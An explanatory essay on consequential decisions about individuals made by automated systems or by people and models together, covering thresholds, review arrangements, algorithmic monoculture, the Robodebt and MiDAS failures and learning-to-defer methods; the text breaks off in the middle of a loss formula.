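# Decisions about individuals: made by a central AI system, or by people and models together

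## What does it mean for a system, or a person and a system together, to decide about someone?

Courts, welfare offices, employers, banks and universities make decisions about individuals, and many have used computers to do so for decades. Sometimes an official reads the file alongside a model's prediction, and sometimes software makes the decision and notifies the person, with no staff member looking at the case unless the person complains. A model here is any procedure that turns facts about a person into a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Programmers may write its rules by hand, or a computer may fit a statistical formula to past cases.

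A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on one person, the decision subject. Examples include refusing a loan, awarding a university place and holding someone in jail before trial. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) draws the line more exactly. It covers decisions about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services together with public benefits. It also covers worse prices or terms if these are likely to shut the person out in practice. It excludes advertising, routine scheduling and the sorting of customer-service calls. It doesn't list bail, so its category is narrower than the ordinary one. The main duties apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's briefing,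 reports a federal court order that bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period.

### From data to review

In a hypothetical case, Dana, a part-time cleaner, applies to her city for a housing allowance. She left one of her two jobs in March, but the wage register the city relies on still lists both. She includes a letter from her former employer confirming that she left.

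The city's system first takes Dana's rent and household from the form and her wages from the register. Her letter goes into the file as a scanned image, which the model does not use. The model then produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is that the claim is ineligible. Dana's score is 0.64, and most of it comes from the second wage, which she no longer earns. The city has set a threshold of 0.60 and refuses claims that score at or above it, so Dana's claim will be refused unless someone steps in.

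Two stages, notice and review, follow the outcome. Notice is the message that tells the decision subject what happened. In Colorado, an organisation whose tool materially influenced an adverse decision will have 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and to explain the person's rights. It must also give notice before using the tool, but a prominent public posting is enough for that. In review, somebody examines the decision again. The Colorado statute gives the person a chance to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though it requires human reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

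*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) divides the middle of this sequence into smaller steps, using an employment service as its example. A model uses a jobseeker's recorded features to predict the chance that he or she will find work within, say, three months, and uses that prediction to recommend a treatment, such as a training course. An official then chooses the treatment that the jobseeker actually gets. The official may know things that the model's inputs leave out, such as Dana's letter. These might also include the jobseeker's race or gender, which the official may take into account without noticing.

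A person can add something to the model's recommendation, or take something away, before the treatment is applied. In a fully automated system, the recommended treatment is the one applied.

### What a threshold does

Dana's city uses the model to detect ineligible claimants, so "ineligible" is the positive result. A false positive is an entitled claimant whom the model marks as ineligible, and a false negative is an ineligible claimant whom it does not mark. In a model built to detect entitlement, the labels would swap. In an invented example, the city receives 1,000 claims, 900 from entitled claimants and 100 from ineligible ones, and the system acts on the score alone.

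| Refuse at or above | Entitled but refused (false positives) | Ineligible but paid (false negatives) | All errors | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 135 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 145 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 45 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 75 | 39% |
| 0.80 | 9 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 69 | 18% |

Every row uses the same model with a different cut-off. Dana, who scores 0.64, loses her allowance in the first two rows and keeps it in the third. At 0.40 the system catches 90 of the 100 ineligible claims, but most of the people it refuses are entitled, because entitled claimants outnumber the others nine to one. A cut-off of 0.80 produces the fewest errors but misses more than half of the ineligible claims. A city that paid everybody without checking would be right 90% of the time, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a system decides well.

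Which row is best depends on how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. If a wrong refusal is *c* times as bad as a wrong payment, the total harm from a threshold is *c* × (false positives) + (false negatives). Of the three thresholds, 0.40 is the least harmful when *c* is below about 0.22, 0.60 when *c* is between about 0.22 and 0.83, and 0.80 when *c* is higher. Once *c* passes about 4.4, the city would do better to pay every claim than to refuse claims automatically at any of these thresholds. Data about claimants can't settle the value of *c*. Somebody at the city has to choose it, and whoever sets the threshold has in effect chosen a range for it, perhaps without realising.

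### Five arrangements

The same model and threshold can be used in quite different procedures. In the table, "reviewer" means the official or employee who sees the model's output and can change the outcome.

| Arrangement | Who sees the case | Who can change the outcome | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides alone | Nobody on the staff | Nobody on the staff; at most a court or other outside body | After the outcome takes effect |
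| The system decides and a person reviews on request | A reviewer, if the decision subject asks | The reviewer | After the outcome takes effect |
| The model recommends and a person decides | A reviewer, with the recommendation in view | The reviewer | Before the outcome takes effect |
| The model decides easy cases and passes on the rest | A reviewer, for the cases passed on | The reviewer, for those cases | Before the outcome for cases passed on; the others follow one of the first two rows |
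| The person judges first and then sees the model's view | A reviewer, at first without the model's output | The reviewer, who may revise the first judgement | Before the outcome takes effect |

If the system decides alone, a refusal goes out to Dana overnight and nobody reads her employer's letter. She can complain to a court or an ombudsman, if she has the time and knows how.

With review on request, she can object, and a caseworker opens the file, finds the letter and reverses the refusal. But by then she may have missed a month's rent, and a neighbour who has the same error in the register but does not object is still refused. Both of these are centralised decisions as long as the city applies one model and one threshold to every claim, because no person judges the case before the decision takes effect.

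Now suppose the model only recommends. The caseworker opens Dana's file and sees "refuse, 0.64" at the top. If he reads on to the letter, he can override the recommendation. If he has forty files to close by evening and clicks "accept", Dana gets the same refusal the automatic system would have sent, with the caseworker's name under it. On paper this is a joint decision, meaning that a person's judgement and a model's output both contribute to it. Whether his judgement actually contributed depends on what he did in the few minutes he had the file open, and courts and regulators have their own tests for that.

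Deferral means passing the hard cases to a person. Suppose the city pays every claim that scores below 0.30, refuses every claim above 0.80, and sends the rest to caseworkers. Dana's claim scores 0.64, so it goes to a caseworker, who can find the letter. If the false wage had been larger, her score might have been 0.85, and the system would have refused her claim without anyone looking at it. The score measures how ineligible she appears from the data, so wrong data can produce an extreme score. Designers have more sophisticated ways to choose which cases to defer, but each needs some signal that a case is hard.

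In the last arrangement, the caseworker reads the file before seeing any score and writes down "pay". Then the screen shows 0.64 and a recommendation to refuse. He may go back to the register, notice the job that ended in March and stand by his first answer, or he may decide that the score probably reflects something he missed, and switch. Either way, the city has a record of his judgment from before the model's output could influence it, which it lacks when the recommendation comes first.

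New rules in the United States do not apply equally to all five arrangements. California's regulations cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's statute also covers tools that guide or assist it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### From officials who judge to designers who set the rules

Public agencies were moving between these arrangements long before machine learning. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, traces part of their appeal to an old conflict in the work of judges, social workers and benefit officers, who should follow fixed rules so that everyone is treated alike, but also use discretion to respond to the particular person. Computers could make decisions more consistent, but people worry that those decisions will be less responsive to the individual.

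The best-known account of the change, Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), follows two Dutch agencies from the days of paper files. It starts with the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with citizens and has real freedom in handling their cases. Officials in the student grants office once had a great deal of this freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

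The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each step that it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. In the terms used above, the agency had gone from a model that recommends to a system that decides with review on request, though the officials' approval had already become close to a formality.

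Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a driver might face a police officer, then a prosecutor, then a judge, and each could weigh the circumstances. Under the new system a camera photographs the licence plate and the collection agency's computers issue a fixed fine. An official with power to judge the case sees it only if the driver appeals. The new law also removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing.

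Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate form a screen-level bureaucracy and the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build and maintain systems and no longer handle individual cases. Their main claim is that discretion moves from caseworkers to system designers, who must turn the vague terms in statutes into code. The designers of the student finance system had to do this for travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. A designer's misreading affects everyone to whom the rule applies, rather than only the people on one official's caseload.

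Bovens and Zouridis did not regard this as simple decline. Software cannot notice, as an official might, who came by car. They cited research from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when officials had full support from expert systems, programs that apply coded legal rules. Most of the errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, so Bovens and Zouridis suspected that the half-automated office might be the worst of their three forms. They also saw a danger that full automation would be rigid, because a fact that matters to justice may have no field on the form. One of their remedies was the hardship clause, which lets citizens raise circumstances that the system cannot handle.

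Two case studies from one country are too few to support a general law, and the article limits its claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed legislation. The claim works best where the law has an "if this, then that" structure, and it does not cover teaching or nursing. Later evidence also suggests that power has passed only partly from officials to programmers. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), an update to the article, reports research that found officials still using their discretion, but less visibly. In the Dutch child benefit scheme, the computer made 77% of decisions in 2014, and officials handled the cases that were flagged for fraud or that involved another country and lacked data. The computer decided about 90% of some 11 million yearly tax returns. Both schemes are examples of deferral, and in both the software chose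 which cases a person would see. Few people would call the ordinary calculation they used artificial intelligence, yet the systems had been added to so many times that even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate the decision rules.

### Whether a person judges, and how far one model reaches

In the Dutch agencies, officials stopped judging cases at the same time as one set of rules came to govern all of them. One change can happen without the other, but the phrase "centralised decision" makes it easy to treat them as a single change, since such a decision has both features.

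Asking whether there is "a human in the loop" tells us whether a person judges each claim, but not whether one model influences many decisions. If ten cities each buy a different model and let it refuse claims automatically, no person judges Dana's claim, but she might fail in one city and succeed in the next. If all ten cities instead share one national model and employ caseworkers who make every final decision, a person judges every claim, but the same model influences all of them.

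The employment service that Tschiatschek and colleagues describe belongs to the shared-model type. A strategic decision-maker, such as a minister, picks one algorithm for the whole service to pursue a public goal. Many practical decision-makers, such as regional officials, then apply or change its recommendations. If the officials can override it freely, the minister has no control over what the service achieves. Even if they can change only a small fraction of cases, the algorithm that looks best on its own may be the wrong choice once they depart from it. The officials also need to coordinate, because each sees only some of the jobseekers and the goal concerns all of them.

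Green makes a related distinction between human oversight in the narrow sense, a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, and democratic or institutional control over whether and how an agency uses the algorithm. Dana's caseworker has the narrow kind. He can correct her score by reading her letter, but he can't change the threshold or fix the wage register. If the register is slow to remove jobs that have ended, caseworkers in all ten cities will see scores that are too high for the same sort of claimant.

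## What changes when one system decides every case?

When ten cities share a wage register that is slow to drop old jobs, the delay raises claimants' scores in all ten, and repairing the register helps claimants in all ten. The argument for centralisation is that one repair can help everyone affected and, more simply, that two people with the same recorded facts will get the same answer.

### The case for a single decider

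US asylum cases show how much human decision-makers can differ. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag concluded that the outcome of a claim depends heavily on which official decides it. They wrote that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the file. Their cross-tabulations showed that an applicant's chances also varied strongly with the judge's gender and earlier career, and with whether the applicant had a lawyer.

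The gap was still there ten years later, when individual judges in San Francisco granted anywhere from 3% to 91% of the asylum claims before them. Differences in caseload may explain some of that range, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. A single model with a single threshold would close the gap, even if it refused 97% of claims everywhere.

Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, but did not ask for quotas. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes a response by the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who cautioned against drastic remedies for the inconsistency.

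*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, also describes a drawback of consistency. A model predicts from recorded facts. A judge's prediction also depends on unrecorded facts, such as a defendant's remorse, and on noise, such as the judge's own tiredness. A court that replaces the judge with the model removes this noise but loses the unrecorded facts. Whether the gain outweighs the loss is an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer for bail by simulating the releases a model would have ordered.

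A single system is also easier to check. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators treat as a warning line. But when they examined each position separately, they found that about one in ten of those with enough data fell below the line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. This check would be hard to run on 156 employers whose recruiters kept no common records. The vendor's own researchers had the records but missed the problem because they looked only at the totals.

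### When the same people lose every time

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, all five will reject about 3 people on average (0.2⁵, or 0.032%). If all five use the same model, and it always makes the same decision about the same applicant, all five will reject the same 2,000 people (20%).

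| Out of 10,000 qualified applicants | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People whom nobody wrongly rejects | 3,277 | 8,000 |
| People whom all five wrongly reject | about 3 | 2,000 |

The employers make the same number of mistakes in both columns. When their errors are independent, most applicants suffer one or two wrong rejections but still get at least one offer. If the employers share a model instead, most applicants suffer no wrong rejections, but a fifth get no offers.

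Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many deciders rely on the same or similar algorithms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made an influential moral argument against it in 2022. They argued that an employer who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is being arbitrary but wrongs nobody by it, because employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting people for their race does wrong them, but for reasons unrelated to arbitrariness. An arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when it governs much of a job or loan market, because a person then loses many important opportunities for a reason that doesn't even serve the employers. Equal error rates between groups would not solve this, since the same individuals could still fail every time. Creel and Hellman therefore focus more on breaking up the uniformity,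 for example by adding some randomness, than on finding and removing each arbitrary criterion.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this objection overlooks the fixed number of jobs. If there are three candidates and two jobs, one person goes without, whether or not the two firms share a ranking. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, but not how many. It also doesn't obviously raise a particular person's risk. Two of the six possible shared rankings leave a given candidate jobless, as do 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, so the risk is one third either way. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because the results follow directly from one ranking.

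I think their reply works for jobs but much less well for benefits or credit, because a welfare office should pay everyone who qualifies, and a lender can often lend to everyone above its cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms with fixed cut-offs let more people through, but they object that in hiring this assumes extra jobs. Some of the people who get through on a second or third try also shouldn't. If five lenders each wrongly approve 10% of bad risks, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will approve 41% of bad risks.

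### How a more accurate model can lead to worse hires

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm throws away information. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a version of it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Nobody can see the candidates' true value, so each firm relies on an imperfect ranking, either from its own recruiter or from an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking, with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

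In an invented example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person one firm hires. It assumes the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors. In this model, each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.50 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.

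| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm hires better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 2.236 each, less than the 2.241 each would have got if both had kept their recruiters. The loss comes from the firm that hires second. With a shared ranking, it has to take the next name on the list after the first choice has gone. Its own recruiter would judge the remaining candidates independently and sometimes pick a good one whom the other ranking had put last.

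Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this trap. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second. The second condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. A good enough algorithm avoids the trap, because two firms using a perfect ranking would hire the two best candidates.

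The theorem shows that the loss can happen but not that it is large, and in the example it is about a quarter of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves open whether this holds in other models. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many, could keep the information that separate algorithms hold, though they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

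### How alike real systems are

Real employers fall somewhere between making independent errors and sharing a single model. The best evidence from actual applications comes from the records of pymetrics, a vendor that had applicants play 12 or 16 online games and reused their results for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore count against someone at more than one employer. But only 42 of the vendor's 555 models served more than one company.

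Even so, among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second would be rejected from every position. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate of total rejection exceeded it for every number of applications. They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but people who applied only to a plausible range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

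These figures don't measure how many of the rejections were mistakes. Some applicants are weaker than others, so five careful recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues compare the figures with an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of total rejections there was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters deliberately made those applications about equally attractive, so the firms had little difference in quality to agree about. The vendor's effect is therefore probably harder to separate from differences in applicant quality than the comparison suggests.

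Employers who buy large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, from different companies may still get similar verdicts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and counted only those that two models both got wrong, so that real differences in quality could not explain the agreement. On one set of multiple-choice questions, such pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

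Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés, in a simulation where every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. In a version where each firm could hire only one person and each person could accept only one job, a single shared model gave the applicants who got jobs a better chance of the job they most wanted, because the favoured few had more offers to choose from. It also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms instead of one was about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Employers, though, got the best results when each used a different company's latest model. Those models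 made fewer mistakes, although the mistakes they made were similar.

The simulation used models from 2024 or earlier. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models released in 2025 or later. They tested each as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and again after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Each test showed the model a vacancy and two invented profiles from the same occupation and asked it to choose one for an interview. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model had chosen independently at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% after post-training.

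Most of that increase seems to come from the models paying more attention, after post-training, to how well a candidate's skills, job titles and degree matched the vacancy. Employers would want this, and it led the models to agree more often on who was weaker. But Bone and colleagues also varied the names and graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles. Candidates whose dates suggested they were over 45 were excluded 20.1% of the time, against 14.5% for those who appeared to be under 35, a difference that qualifications can't explain. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, so an older applicant could not count on escaping the bias by applying to a firm that used a different supplier.

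The ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, and the profiles contained much less information than real résumés, so 17.3% is not an estimate for the products employers buy today. Still, neither study gives reason to expect models to become less alike as they improve.

### Equally accurate models, different answers

Models can agree more than chance would predict and still disagree about many people. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose Dana's city is choosing between two models that each get 75 of 1,000 claims wrong. If 40 of those errors are the same, each model makes 35 errors that the other avoids, so the two disagree about 70 people. The city can't choose between them on accuracy, but Dana loses her allowance under the model that scores her at 0.64 and keeps it under the one that scores her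 at 0.57.

A small change in a model's training data can change where it ranks an applicant. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for an experiment in university admissions, using the same features and method but slightly different historical data. The two performed about equally well overall, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Many of those applicants may have moved by only one tenth, and a move matters only if it crosses a cutoff used in the decision. For applicants near a cutoff, though, the result depends partly on which data was chosen to train the model, a choice unrelated to them.

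This weakens the promise of equal treatment. One model treats identical files identically, at least until the agency retrains it. But the line it draws between Dana and a neighbour with a slightly different file may be no better justified than the line another model would have drawn. When ten cities use ten models, these arbitrary choices harm different people in different places. A single national model applies the same choices everywhere, so the people it harms can't get a different answer by moving. An agency could at least run several good models and look for the cases on which they disagree. Those disagreements would show where the evidence is too weak to support a confident answer, though they wouldn't reveal the right one.

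### Robodebt

The best-known failure of a centralised system is an automated Australian government scheme nicknamed Robodebt. Between 2016 and 2019, the government used it to recover money from people it believed had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The scheme involved no machine learning.

Robodebt's computer system compared the earnings that benefit recipients had to declare every fortnight with the yearly totals the tax office held from their employers, and picked out people whose figures didn't match. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year themselves, and might ask an employer for payslips. The new system instead sent recipients a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference, sometimes for a job that had ended years before. At its peak it produced about 20,000 letters a week.

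If the person did not reply, or could not find the old payslips, the system divided the yearly earnings evenly between fortnights, recalculated the benefit and issued a debt. For example, somebody might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and be unemployed for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Under a simple rule invented for this example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150.

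| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | not claimed | A$175 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | none | A$425 |

The system would bill A$5,525 (13 × A$425) to a person who had declared all their income correctly and owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but the wrong one for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

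In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a first settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had already collected about A$751 million of this.

In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The Commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, and that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging in this way would need a change in the law.

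Evidence from the inquiry led the victims to reopen their case, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the court has approved the deal and that the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The compensation will go to about 125,000 people, and a planned law would exempt it from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

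### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. From October 2013, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over three months and treat the result as evidence of undeclared work. The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

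The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. A wider state review, completed in 2017, found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automatic findings were wrong, compared with about 44% of some 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part.

### Which failures came from removing people?

The Michigan figures are the closest thing to a direct comparison, and they suggest that staff prevented a large share of the errors. The size of that share is uncertain because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have handled easier ones. The error rate in cases staff handled was still 44%, and employees working with the same records and software wrongly accused thousands of people.

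Fraud also differs from overpayment in that the person must knowingly mislead the agency. Neither a mismatch between two wage records nor an unopened message can show what the person knew. An investigator who telephoned the claimant could have heard an innocent explanation, so removing the investigator took away the main chance of getting evidence of what the claimant knew.

Robodebt was unlawful because of its averaging rule. An official who divided A$26,000 by 26 and sent the demand herself would have claimed the same false debt, just as unlawfully. There is no strong reason to think that officials would have refused to apply the rule. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials themselves demanded ruinous repayments from parents under a harsh reading of the law.

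But removing staff did change two things in Australia. First, officials no longer found out what people had actually earned. An official who asked the employer for payslips would have seen 13 fortnights with wages and 13 without, and would not have needed an average. The government could have kept the computer matching and still avoided most of the false debts if someone had obtained the payslips before it claimed any money. It could also have automated that step if employers had reported wages to it every fortnight.

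The other change was speed. Staff who investigated 20,000 cases a year would have needed more than two decades to reach 433,000 people, even if they had used averaging in every case. Long before then, some of the first few thousand people would have appealed, and a tribunal or court would have had time to stop the remaining cases.

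## How can a decision be divided between a person and a model?

Robodebt and MiDAS were fast because most demands went out before any staff member had looked at the case. An agency can try to keep much of that speed by giving people only some of the cases, or only part of each decision. It then needs a rule for when the person's answer should count. The rule can improve on the model only by picking out cases that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and nobody knows which cases those are when the decision is made.

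### How much there is to gain

Suppose a caseworker and a model each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases without seeing the other's answers. The model is right in 850 and the caseworker in 800. Whether the two would make a good team depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong, which can't be worked out from these totals.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
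| Person wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use Ω for the share of cases in which the person is right and the model wrong, and R for the reverse. Here Ω is 6% and R is 11%, and both are right in 740 of 1,000 cases. A perfect selector, who always chose the right answer when either of them had it, would therefore get 740 + 60 + 110 = 910 cases right.

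In general, if B is the share of cases that both get right, the model's accuracy is B + R, the person's is B + Ω, and the perfect selector's is B + Ω + R. Perfect selection therefore beats the model by Ω and the person by R, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller number, min(Ω, R). In the example, that is 60 cases. Complementarity means that the person and model together do better than the better of the two alone, and min(Ω, R) is the largest such gain possible from any rule for choosing between their answers.

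In practice, whoever chooses between the caseworker's answer and the model's will make mistakes. The two disagree in 170 cases, and in a yes-or-no case exactly one of them is right. Always siding with the model settles 110 of these disagreements correctly, so whoever settles them must be right in more than 110, about 65%, to beat the model alone. Tossing a coin would settle 85 correctly and lower the total number of correct decisions to 825. A supervisor who was right in 80% of the disagreements would raise the total to 876 and achieve less than half of the possible gain over the model alone.

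The ceiling also depends on whether the caseworker and the model tend to fail on the same cases. If their errors were independent, the caseworker would get 80% of the model's 150 errors right, and Ω would be 120 cases instead of 60. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of cases that both get wrong, minus the share expected by chance. Here the overlap is 9% − (20% × 15%) = 6%, and each percentage point of it lowers both Ω and R by one point. The overlap grows when a caseworker relies on the same faulty wage register as the model and shrinks when the caseworker reads Dana's letter.

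### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is to give the person the cases in which the model is unsure. Engineers call this rejection learning, and it goes back to C. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Suppose that handing over a case is always *c* times as bad as making an error. The model should then decide only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, it hands over every case in which its confidence is below 90%, because deciding those cases itself would be worse on average.

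This assumes that the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that the model is right in nine out of ten of the cases to which it gives 90%. Its confidence must also be higher in the cases it gets right than in those it gets wrong. A model that was right 85% of the time and reported 85% confidence in every case would be calibrated, but it would be no help in choosing which cases go to a person. Wrong data, such as Dana's false wage, can make a model more confident in the cases it gets wrong.

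Other rules use the person's confidence too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried one that uses the person's judgment only if the model's confidence is below one threshold and the person's is above another, and a second that uses the judgment of whichever is more confident. The second rule might improve accuracy, but it saves no work because a person has to judge every case first.

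### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for how accurate the person is. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients would do better with the model's uncertain answer.

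Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on past cases that include the person's decisions. For each case, the loss (a number that training is meant to reduce) is (1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss), where *s* is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides. If the person's loss is the same in every case, learning to defer becomes the threshold method.

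Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system as:

L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | In Dana's city |
|---|---|---|
| x | The facts the model receives | Rent, household and registered wages |
| y | The correct answer | Whether the claimant is really entitled |
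| h(x) | The model's answer | Pay or refuse |
| m | The person's answer, which may rest on facts outside x | The caseworker's decision after reading the letter |
| r(x) | The rule that assigns the case: 0 for the model, 1 for the person | Who handles this claim |
| 1(…) | 1 if the statement in brackets is true, otherwise 0 | Counts an error, or shows who decided |
| E | The average over all cases | The average over all claims |

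In each case, only the answer of whoever decides can count as an error. The best possible rule is therefore to defer to the person when, given x, the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

Suppose the model is 70% sure about two kinds of claim, those with irregular wages and those that involve another country. Caseworkers get 90% of the irregular-wage claims right but only 60% of the foreign ones. A confidence threshold treats both kinds alike, while the optimal rule sends the irregular-wage claims to caseworkers and leaves the foreign ones with the model.

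The formula can also account for the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring at α × (the person's error) + β. With α at 1 and β at 0.05, a case should go to the caseworker only if she is at least five percentage points more likely than the model to be right.

Training needs one more step. A computer improves a model through many small adjustments, but a count of errors changes in jumps, so it gives no guidance on which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth loss. They add "defer" as an extra answer beside "pay" and "refuse", and the model divides a total weight of 100% among the three. The loss for each past case is:

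−log p(y) − 1(m = y) × log p(defer)

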